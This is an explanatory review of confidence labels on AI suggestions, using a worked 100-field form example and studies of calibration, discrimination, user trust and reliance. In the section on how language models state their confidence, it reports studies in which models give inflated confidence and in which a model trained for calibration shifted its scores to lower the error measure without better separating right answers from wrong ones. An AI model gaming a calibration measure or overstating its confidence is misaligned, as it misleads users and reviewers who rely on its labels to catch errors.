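# Confidence labels on AI suggestions: do users trust them the right amount?

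## What is a confidence label, and what would it mean to trust it the right amount?

A confidence label is a mark on a single AI suggestion, such as "high", "low" or "87%", that gives the system's estimate of how likely the suggestion is to be right. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the hope that such labels will let people save their checking effort for the outputs the system reports as unreliable.

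Suppose a system pre-fills a form with 100 fields. It labels 80 of the values "confident", and 95% of those are right. It labels the other 20 "low confidence", and 60% of those are right.

| Label | Fields | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Low confidence | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Whole form | 100 | 88 | 12 |

A user who follows the labels perfectly, checking only the doubtful fields and catching every error in them, corrects 8 errors and submits 4. Those 4 are unflagged errors, meaning wrong suggestions that carry a "confident" label or no warning, and they make up a third of the form's original errors.

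The labels are still useful. Checking the 20 low-confidence fields finds 8 of the 12 errors, while checking 20 fields at random would find between two and three on average. Finding one error takes an average of 2.5 checks among the low-confidence fields and 20 among the confident ones. That gives a busy person a decent reason to skip the confident fields, which is also why the errors there go uncorrected.

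### Three links

For labels to improve the form that a user finally submits, three separate things have to go right.

- **Label to truth.** The labels have to match how often the values are right. If only 85% of the confident values were right, the same careful user would submit 12 errors instead of 4.
- **Label to belief.** The user has to take the label for what it is worth. Someone who reads "confident" as "verified", or "low confidence" as "wrong", has a false belief about an accurate label.
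- **Belief to action.** The user has to act on the belief. A clerk with 40 forms left at half past four may know quite well that four in ten of the doubtful values are wrong, and accept them anyway.

A bad final form does not show which step failed, and fixing one step may not help if another still fails. For instance, more accurate percentages make no difference to a user who never looks at them.

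### Label to truth: calibration and discrimination

Confidence labels can be accurate in two ways. Label calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of suggestions that are right. For example, a label of 80% is well calibrated if 80% of the suggestions with that label are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right suggestions from wrong ones, regardless of its average level.

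A system can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. Servajean and Servajean imagine a respondent who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. The discrimination is perfect, since anyone who knew the pattern could pick out all the errors, but the calibration is terrible because the answers marked 99% are never right. In the 100-field form, where 88 values are right, a system that printed "88%" beside every field would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which fields to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports something close to this in practice. On some datasets, a model's confidence was much the same whether its answer was right or wrong.

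A milder weakness in discrimination also lets errors through. Suppose 90% of the 80 confident values and 80% of the 20 doubtful ones were right, and the labels stated exactly those percentages. The labels would be perfectly calibrated, but the form would contain 12 errors. A user who checked only the doubtful fields would correct 4 and submit the other 8.

The remedies differ as well. Calibration is often fixable after the fact, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes, with techniques such as Platt scaling, which fits a curve from the system's raw scores to the observed rate of right answers. A curve of this kind would rescue the respondent with the 99% errors. It could do nothing for the form marked "88%" throughout, because it has no way to pull apart two values that share the same score. (Psychologists call the second property metacognitive sensitivity, and forecasters sometimes call it resolution.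 *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) applies the psychologists' pair of terms to people and language models alike.)

A system with only two labels also needs a threshold, the confidence score at which it switches from one label to the other. Raising the threshold labels more fields as doubtful. The user then has more to check, and fewer errors, or at worst the same number, remain under the confident label.

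### Label to belief: trust that matches capability

Concern about people trusting machines too much or too little is older than AI suggestions. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who studied automation in settings such as aviation, called these two failures misuse and disuse, and later researchers kept the terms. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead operators to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. The 100-field form has a similar problem, since 12 of its 20 low-confidence marks are on correct values.

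*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, ties both over-reliance and under-reliance on automation to trust. In one of its examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In another, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. The review defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability; it is overtrust when it exceeds that capability and distrust when it falls short.

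They add two requirements that are important for labels. Trust should have resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. It should also have specificity, meaning that it applies to a particular function or moment and not just to the whole system. A user of the 100-field form who believes "this software is right about 88% of the time" has an accurate belief about the software overall but a poor one about nearly every field. The labels are meant to replace that single belief with two, 95% for some fields and 60% for others.

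The word "calibrated" can therefore describe either a label or a person. A person's trust is calibrated when their belief in a suggestion matches how often suggestions with that label are right. This is possible even when the label is badly calibrated. For example, if values marked "99%" are right three times in four, a user who has learned to give them a 75% chance of being right has calibrated trust. *Learning to Trust* (2026) models such a belief using baseline trust and sensitivity to the stated confidence. A user might trust everything a little too much, or might have about the right level of trust overall but see too little difference between a high label and a low one. These mistakes probably need different corrections.

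### Belief to action: reliance

Reliance is whether a person accepts, changes or rejects a suggestion. Overreliance means accepting wrong suggestions, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) maps these onto the older terms misuse and disuse, and treats overreliance as a typically unintended action, not a feeling.

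Two tendencies push people towards these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found it in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, where people discount a machine's advice because they regard the machine as inferior, sometimes when its judgment is better.

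Trust affects whether people rely on a system but does not determine it. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a system and still not use it, because they lack the time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who review 22 experiments on AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that a person may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for a record of which suggestions people accepted and rejected.

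A record of which fields users check doesn't by itself show how much they trust the labels, because the decision to check also depends on the stakes. A perfect check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the burden of checking. Low-confidence fields, with a 40% chance of error, are therefore worth checking when an error would be more than 2.5 times as bad as having to make a check, and confident fields, with a 5% chance, when it would be more than 20 times as bad. Between those two thresholds, the right policy is to check only the low-confidence fields. On a form where a wrong value could send someone the wrong drug, a user who checks all 100 fields may still trust the labels the right amount.

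Studies also define overreliance and underreliance differently, which changes the numbers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, which the study counts as underreliance. They were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, which it counts as overreliance. The two percentages have different denominators, so they do not directly show which error was more frequent. The second figure also excludes cases where a person had no answer of their own and accepted a wrong one. Those cases count as overreliance under the simpler definition, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view.

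### An early test with pilots

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a changing statement of confidence helps people more than a fixed one. Their decision aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice building up on the aircraft in flight. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other group saw the aid's current confidence on a display.

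*Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), a dissertation on the same question, reports that the first group knew the aid was 70% reliable, while the second saw the confidence level for the current case and the four before it. The first group resembled a user of the form who knows that 88 of the 100 values are right but not which ones to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter argue that users given this kind of information cannot decide case by case whether to follow the advice.

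In this demanding task, the experienced pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the truth. According to Price, the group with the fixed figure made twice as many errors on the main task and was more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, especially under heavy workload.

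The study compared two kinds of information about reliability, so it cannot show how much a confidence display helps over having no information at all. Every pilot in both groups missed an equipment failure that they were also supposed to watch for. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display placed no extra burden on attention. Price rightly objects that the measure cannot detect an extra burden if every pilot misses the failure.

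Price then ran a test that did include a group with no confidence display. Participants chose prescription drug plans with a decision aid, and the display made no difference to their trust or performance. Price doubted that they were using the confidence information at all. Choosing a drug plan is very different from handling ice as a pilot, and both results can be true, but together they make it hard to assume that a label will have an effect just because it is displayed.

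### Why a pre-filled value differs from advice

All of this assumes that there is a correct answer to compare the suggestion with. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that the idea of calibrated trust developed around well-defined problems in industrial and other work settings, and that researchers have since stretched it to open-ended decisions where nobody can say what "correct" would be, or where the person's goals change along the way. Their objection applies to career advice or a choice of treatment, but much less to a date of birth or an invoice total, which a document can settle. Some forms also contain open-ended fields, such as "severity of complaint", and for those a claim of 95% accuracy is only as meaningful as the standard used to decide which answers are correct.

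Forms raise a different difficulty because most experiments on AI advice use the judge-advisor system, in which a person answers first, then sees the AI's suggestion and may revise. Raees and Papangelis found this order in 20 of their 22 studies. Only 4 presented the advice together with the task, and some studies did both.

A pre-filled value is one the system has entered and that stands unless the user changes it. A user who does nothing with advice leaves the question unanswered or keeps their own first answer, but a user who does nothing on a pre-filled form accepts every value, and can submit all 12 errors without deciding about any of them. Work on automation similarly distinguishes aids that recommend an action from aids that carry it out unless the operator vetoes it in time, and pre-filling is closer to the second kind.

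Undercorrection is leaving a wrong pre-filled value in place, and overcorrection is changing one that was right. Undercorrection resembles overreliance, but it includes users who never looked at the field as well as those who weighed the value and believed it, and their submitted forms look the same.

A pre-filled form also doesn't record the user's own first answer, which several standard measures require. Researchers often count how many people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how many kept a right answer despite wrong advice. They can't compute either number from a pre-filled form without knowing or guessing what the user would have entered in an empty field.

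## How often are suggestions labelled confident actually right?

In studies from 2026, about 82% to more than 99% of answers in the most confident group were right, depending on the study. The range partly reflects differences in how hard the tasks were and how the systems determined their confidence.

### From a score to a label

Suppose a model reads an invoice and enters "1,482.50" as the total. Language models write in short pieces of text called tokens and assign each one a probability. For this total, the probabilities might be 0.99, 1.00, 0.71, 1.00 and 0.98, with 0.71 for "482". The developer has to turn these five numbers into one score. The product (0.69) and the lowest probability (0.71) reflect the uncertainty about "482", but the mean (0.94) and the first token's probability (0.99) hide it.

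A developer can also ask the model to rate how sure it is, say from 0 to 100. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities, but some models give nearly the same rating every time. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven small models on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of answers came with a stated confidence of 95% or more, and two models never went below 50%. Replacing the number with ten verbal categories didn't help, because five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right. Cacioli tested only one minimal prompt for each format, so more careful prompts might work better.

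A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. Five runs take five times as much computation as one and allow only a few possible scores. They can also all produce the same wrong answer, since a model that reads a smudged 3 as an 8 may do so every time.

The fourth method is a probe, a small classifier that the developer trains to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. It needs past answers already marked right or wrong and access to the model's internals, which commercial services often don't give. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) built probes for a model that forecasts world events, and the probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. The model's internal activity therefore contains at least some information about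 likely errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

When the suggestion is a value taken from a document, the developer can also check whether it appears on the page. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a paper on financial documents, treats a value that appears nowhere in the page's recognised text as a strong sign of error, and one that appears in several places as ambiguous.

Whichever score the developer picks, they usually still have to fit a calibration curve to the raw scores and set a threshold, say "high" from 0.95 upwards, based on how many errors they can tolerate. Some systems skip both steps and let the model choose between "high", "medium" and "low" itself. Nobody knows where the threshold is in those systems until they check the labels against the truth.

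### Three ways to score the labels

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. It sorts the suggestions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that are right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of suggestions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Zero is perfect.

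The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right suggestion and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as a count over every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. A pair earns a full point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point for a tie:

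$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}+\tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A score of 1 means that every right suggestion ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

The table shows all three for the form with 100 fields, of which 88 are right. The first row has the accurate labels, the second has inflated labels on the same two groups of fields, and the third has the same label on every field.

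| Labels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "95%" on 80 fields, "60%" on 20 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.77 |
| "99%" on the same 80, "90%" on the same 20 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.77 |
| "88%" on all 100 | 0 | 0.106 | 0.50 |

The AUROC of 0.77 is calculated by pairing each of the 88 right values with each of the 12 wrong ones, which makes 1,056 pairs. In 608 pairs, the right value is in the confident group and the wrong one is in the doubtful group. In 48 pairs, it is the other way round. The remaining 400 pairs are ties, because both values are in the same group. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (608 + 200) / 1,056.

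The third row is the form on which every suggestion is marked "88%". Confidence equals accuracy in its single bin, so the ECE is zero. Every pair of a correct and an incorrect suggestion is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* to explain why they report AUROC alongside ECE.

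The Brier score barely separates the second row from the third, although the second set of labels would help a reviewer and the third would not. It mixes the two properties, and one can split it into parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.106 for this form. Resolution is the credit for sorting the fields into groups with different accuracy, and it is 0.020 for both of the first two rows. In the second row, a penalty of 0.019 for inflated percentages cancels nearly all of that credit.

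Confidence signals from real models can also have similar ECEs but different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement across answers and a signal from inside the model. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively, too close to rank, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The ECE comparison is rough because each signal's pooled figure comes from a different set of questions. Still, someone choosing between these signals on ECE alone would have had no reason to prefer agreement.

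ECE can also miss errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose half of a system's values are labelled 92% and are always right, while the other half are labelled 98% and are right 90% of the time. If both fall into a bin from 90% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. But every label is off by 8 points, and the values labelled 98% are less accurate than those labelled 92%.

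High accuracy flatters ECE and the Brier score alike. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a system which reports high confidence on everything can get a deceptively low ECE when most answers are right. For the Brier score, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a formula for a system that always reports the same confidence $q$ and is right a share $a$ of the time:

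$$\mathrm{Brier}=q^2+a(1-2q)$$

If every value is labelled "90%", the Brier score improves from 0.17 when 80% of the values are correct to 0.05 when 95% are correct, even though the labels are the same.

AUROC doesn't have this problem, but it describes the whole ranking and doesn't measure the accuracy of any one label. To know how often "confident" values are right, readers need the accuracy above the threshold and the share of values that clear it. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan P M, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) shows why the share matters. One version of its system had an AUROC of 0.98 and an ECE of 0.006 for judging whether it had found the right place on the page for each value. It had found the right place only 2% of the time, so giving nearly everything a low score was enough to do well. At the paper's threshold, it would have accepted about 1% of the fields.

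### How well language models state their confidence

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 language models. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times and gave a probability for each answer. A quarter of the questions were about facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The others covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic and the recall of single words from well-known texts.

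Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time would expect to score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that.

One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. But the volunteer was right less often, 70.5% of the time against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If each had always given a confidence equal to their own accuracy, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and the model 0.143, so the volunteer's actual ratings lowered the score by 0.103 and the model's by 0.040. This is only one person, but it shows that a good Brier score can come mostly from being right often rather than from knowing which answers are right.

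Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, looked at work closer to office paperwork. In this September 2026 audit, models from six companies answered each of 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents three times. In one condition the models had only the documents they needed, and in the other they had to search the full folder. The table shows, for two of the models, the answers they gave with a confidence of 90 or more.

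| Model | Documents | Answers at 90–100 | Mean stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Only those needed | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full folder | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Only those needed | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full folder | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about 16 points, and its confidence score barely varied. With the full folder, it gave only five answers a score below 90. Four of those were wrong, so a low score was a good warning, but the other 22 wrong answers all had scores of 90 or above.

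Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely across the confidence scale. Answers it rated between 80% and 89% were right 65% of the time in both conditions, far less often than those it rated 90% or above. A reviewer could have made good use of that difference, even though the stated confidence of about 86% for the lower group was some 20 points too high.

The real gaps are probably somewhat smaller, because Sánchez's grading program sometimes marked right answers wrong for their form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". A more lenient program changed 46 answers from wrong to right across the six models. In the full-folder condition, 72% of the answers originally graded wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more. After provisional corrections, about half of the wrong answers did.

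Both tests cover particular models at one point in time, and later models may do better or worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest Google models in ConfidenceBench, but it was the worst calibrated of all the models tested and did worse than Google's previous generation.

A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to give an answer more than whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models later saw their answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, stated confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. Its AUROC for correctness was between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities.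 Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

If a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence falls below some level, its confidence will be a very good predictor of whether it answers, even if that confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything it had in common with the token probabilities. What was left still predicted whether the model answered, but was close to chance at predicting correctness. The argument depends on the token probabilities capturing most of the model's evidence about correctness, which seems reasonable here because stated confidence added very little to them. A "95%" from such a model is thus partly a measure of its tendency to give an answer rather than withhold it.

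Models are also more confident in answers that appear as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers to exam questions, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models' confidence in an answer averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to improve calibration. But the effect varies too much for one fixed correction. On a verbal scale, it was under 3 points for one model and 46 for another.

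The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant was the larger cause of overconfidence in that study. It raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13 on average, while accuracy rose by less than 4 points.

More training can bring average confidence back down without making the labels better at separating right suggestions from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for well-calibrated confidence. Its calibration error (ECE) fell, but its AUROC, which measures that separation, did not improve. The model had shifted its confidence scores among a few high values until the average was about right, which is close to labelling every field "88%". Both measures improved when they first trained the model on examples spread across the whole confidence scale.

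### Labels on form fields

Simple confidence scores don't do much better when a model extracts values from a document than when it answers open questions, even though extraction is a narrower task. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested these scores on invoice fields, where GPT-4o failed on about 26% of the values. The AUROC was 0.705 for mean token probability, 0.692 for stated confidence, and 0.744 for agreement across five answers.

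Kumar attributes many errors to the document. If the scan is blurred or the text-recognition software misreads a digit, the model may copy the wrong digit with complete confidence. A score based on text recognition alone, including how clearly the software could read the relevant part of the page, reached 0.896. A score combining 40 signals, including whether two different ways of reading the document agreed, reached 0.928.

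In the combined system's top confidence band, 99.1% of values were right, but the test set had only 267 fields, so that figure depends on very few errors. The system's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was poor at first, at 0.199. Fitting a curve on separate data reduced it to 0.034 and barely changed the AUROC, which measures how well confidence scores separate right values from wrong ones.

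*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of confidence scores on form fields, from a system in government use in Bangladesh. A model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card drafts the record from a scanned page of a handwritten register, and a staff member checks the draft. Each field's confidence score is the lowest token probability in its value. Staff check a page quickly if every field scores at least 0.99, and review it in full otherwise.

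The lowest token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, depending on the field. The first token's probability had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.64 on the register's index pages, because a misread digit is often not the first one. An earlier benchmark on other documents found the first token's probability more informative than the average over the field, so developers need to test which measure works best on their own documents.

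The researchers tested the rule on index pages from 15 villages that the model had not seen in training. The rule passed 2,702 pages, 53% of the total. Of these, 19 contained an error, so 99.3% were fully correct, compared with 86.8% of all pages. These figures imply that about 73% of the pages sent to full review were also fully correct.

The researchers chose the 0.99 threshold after looking at some pages from the test villages, which could have made the result look better than it was. A stricter procedure that used only other villages gave almost the same threshold and 99.2% accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy against older manual transcriptions, whose error rate nobody had checked.

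The developers of the Bengali system set the threshold, whereas the seven language models tested in *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues, 2026) chose their own confidence labels. The models read descriptions of bioassays, which are laboratory tests of how a substance affects a biological system, and identified the kind of biological material each test used. On 1,097 records, answers that the models marked "high" disagreed with the existing database label at most 5% of the time. In a second task, identifying how each test detects its result, such answers disagreed up to 10% of the time.

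Only two models used "medium" in the first task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's medium answers disagreed with the database 33% of the time, and GPT-OSS 20B's disagreed 100% of the time. GPT-OSS 20B disagreed with the database on fewer than 50 records in total, so its 100% is based on few answers. Even so, a user who learned what "medium" meant from one model would badly misjudge the other's medium answers.

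These rates measure disagreement with the database, which itself contains mistakes. Two human-curated sources disagreed on 24 of 236 records. A senior curator who reviewed 17 disputed records immediately sided with the majority of the models on six, and did so on six more after seeing the evidence those models had cited. The second six are weaker support for the models, since a persuasive explanation can change someone's mind even if it is wrong.

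The lowest error rates come from a company's audit of its own product, and that audit reports no confidence labels. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice agent from the company Hippocratic AI that talks to patients by phone and fills in forms from the conversation. Human reviewers rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of calls. They corrected 0.117% of the fields in one period in late 2025 and 0.17% in another. They may have missed some errors if they worked from the values already filled in.

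About one field in 700 is wrong, so a label of "99.9%" on every value would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help find the errors. A useful label would have to pick out very rare errors, and many of those start outside the model that fills in the form. Mukherjee and colleagues traced the cause to speech recognition or the surrounding software in 60% of the calls with an error. If a patient says "fifty" and the speech recogniser writes "fifteen", the next model receives clean text with no sign of the mistake. For names, dates, medicines and other important fields, the system reads the value back to the caller and asks for confirmation.

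### Right on average, wrong for one type of field

Take the 80 confident fields on the example form, 76 of which are right. Suppose 70 of them are printed and 10 are handwritten.

| Confident fields | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 70 | 69 | 98.6% |
| Handwritten | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| All | 80 | 76 | 95% |

Suggestions labelled "95%" are right 95% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time in handwritten fields, which contain three of the four unflagged errors. A single calibration curve cannot correct this, because it gives the same label to printed and handwritten values that have the same score.

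Accuracy in the land records also varied between villages. In seven of the 15 villages, every passed page was correct, but in five, between 96.0% and 98.9% of passed pages were correct. Three of those five had fewer than 60 passed pages, so one or two errors can account for much of the shortfall.

The fields on those records also differ a great deal. The owner details run to about 150 characters, and the model got them exactly right only 31% of the time. With so many tokens, the lowest token probability is rarely above 0.99, and only 0.6% of records cleared that threshold for this field. The rule therefore hid few errors in the owner details, but people still had to check almost all of them in full. A lower threshold for the whole record would pass more owner details but also let through more errors in the plot numbers.

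The reliability of confidence scores also depends on the type of task. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) found the scores most trustworthy when a model looked up a value or gave a structured answer, and least trustworthy for free-form descriptions. It also found that pooling results across models can hide a weakness. One method seemed to work equally well in English and Chinese when the researchers pooled the results from all five models, but it did worse in Chinese within four of them.

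Confidence labels are even less reliable on new types of form. Harikrishnan P M and colleagues trained their confidence system on invoices and other business documents, partly by reading the internal state of a model that locates each value on the page. The system's AUROC for distinguishing right values from wrong ones was between 0.91 and 0.94 on similar documents, but fell to about 0.6 on notices about large shareholdings and just under 0.8 on registration forms for foreign agents. The separate model that extracted the values was more accurate on these new forms than on the familiar documents, so checking its accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem with the labels.

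Expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from below 0.04 on the familiar documents to between 0.35 and 0.48 on the registration forms. Since 86% of the values on those forms were right, most of that error must come from confidence that was too low, and users would have seen many unnecessary warnings.

A modest amount of checking recovered some of the lost accuracy. The system also scores whether it has found the right place on the page. Using about 120 checked fields from each of the two new forms, shareholding notices and registration forms, raised the AUROC of that score from 0.641 to 0.905 on one form and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other.

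Rare types of field may not supply even that many examples. If a developer checks 10 handwritten values and finds 7 right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. This range weakly suggests that "95%" is too high for handwriting, but it is far too wide to show what the label should be.

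## Do people follow the labels, and do their final answers improve?

People usually accept a suggestion more readily when the system shows high confidence in it, though the size of the effect varies a lot between studies. The evidence that their final answers improve is much weaker. A user who rejects a doubtful value still has to enter something in the form, and accuracy improves only if the replacements are right more often than the original values.

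In an early study, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict other people's incomes with help from a machine-learning model. Their first experiment had 72 participants and expressed the model's confidence as the number of times out of 10 that it would be correct. People followed high-confidence predictions more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no more accurate. They also struggled with the cases that the model was unsure about, so overruling it did little to improve accuracy.

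### How strongly people follow a label

People can follow a warning quite closely. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recorded conversations from a puzzle game. In the game, a person describes a piece, and an AI system picks one and places it out of the person's sight. Participants read the AI's message after a move and chose whether to accept it or intervene. Three groups of 42 people saw messages that described the chosen piece exactly. These groups differed only in where the researchers had added a sentence of doubt.

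| Where the doubts appeared | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 79% | 57% |
| On about half of the wrong moves and no right ones | 74% | 36% |
| Where the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

The doubts in the middle row helped a great deal, but the researchers placed them using the answer key, which a real system would not have. The doubts in the last row were hardly better than random. Of the 42 moves they marked, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all the moves in the study.

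Participants seem to have followed doubts that were placed on right moves too. They accepted 49% of these moves, while the group that saw no doubts accepted 87% of them. For wrong moves, the figures were 41% and 57%. These results don't suggest that people could tell a well-placed doubt from a misplaced one, but only 13 right moves carried a doubt, and the overall differences between the two groups were not statistically significant.

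Hedges had a smaller effect on people answering medical questions. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions using any resources they liked, including web search. One group had no AI help. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and two of these groups saw hedges on half of the answers.

People's final answers matched the AI's 80.9% of the time when the AI didn't hedge, and 74.8% of the time when it used first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but..."). People who never saw the AI's answers matched them 58.4% of the time. Seeing unhedged answers therefore raised agreement by about 22 points, and the hedges removed about 6 of those.

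Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") lowered overall agreement less, to 77.6%, a drop that could be chance. But people who saw them distinguished more sharply between answers, agreeing with 84.7% of the unhedged ones and 70.9% of the hedged ones. With first-person hedges, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that could be chance. People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system again. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system, while "it's not clear" made them warier of the particular answer, as a confidence label should. Groups of just over 90 people are too small to settle this, but it would be worth testing before choosing a label's wording.

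The largest of these experiments found the smallest effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with one of these:

- a "high" or "low" confidence label in words
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
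- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing the answer's sources
- source icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt
- no indicator at all.

People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average on a five-point scale, and people who saw a low-confidence one rated it at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Accuracy ratings did not differ reliably between types of indicator, or between any type and no indicator.

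Participants were hardly better at noticing whether the answer was actually right. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, even though one of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. A label with no connection to the truth therefore moved ratings as much as the truth did. (The researchers paired high and low labels with right and wrong answers alike.)

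But people in this experiment rated a single response and didn't have to accept or reject anything. Each person also saw only one label. Someone who sees "low confidence" beside three fields on a form and "high confidence" beside the rest may react more strongly to the contrast than to either label alone.

Confidence scores also did not strongly predict whether teams switched answers in the quiz tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Teams gave their own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. One of the researchers watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer with AI help. Agreement between the AI teammates accounted for 54.8% of these decisions, the team's own knowledge for 35.0%, and confidence scores for 2.2%.

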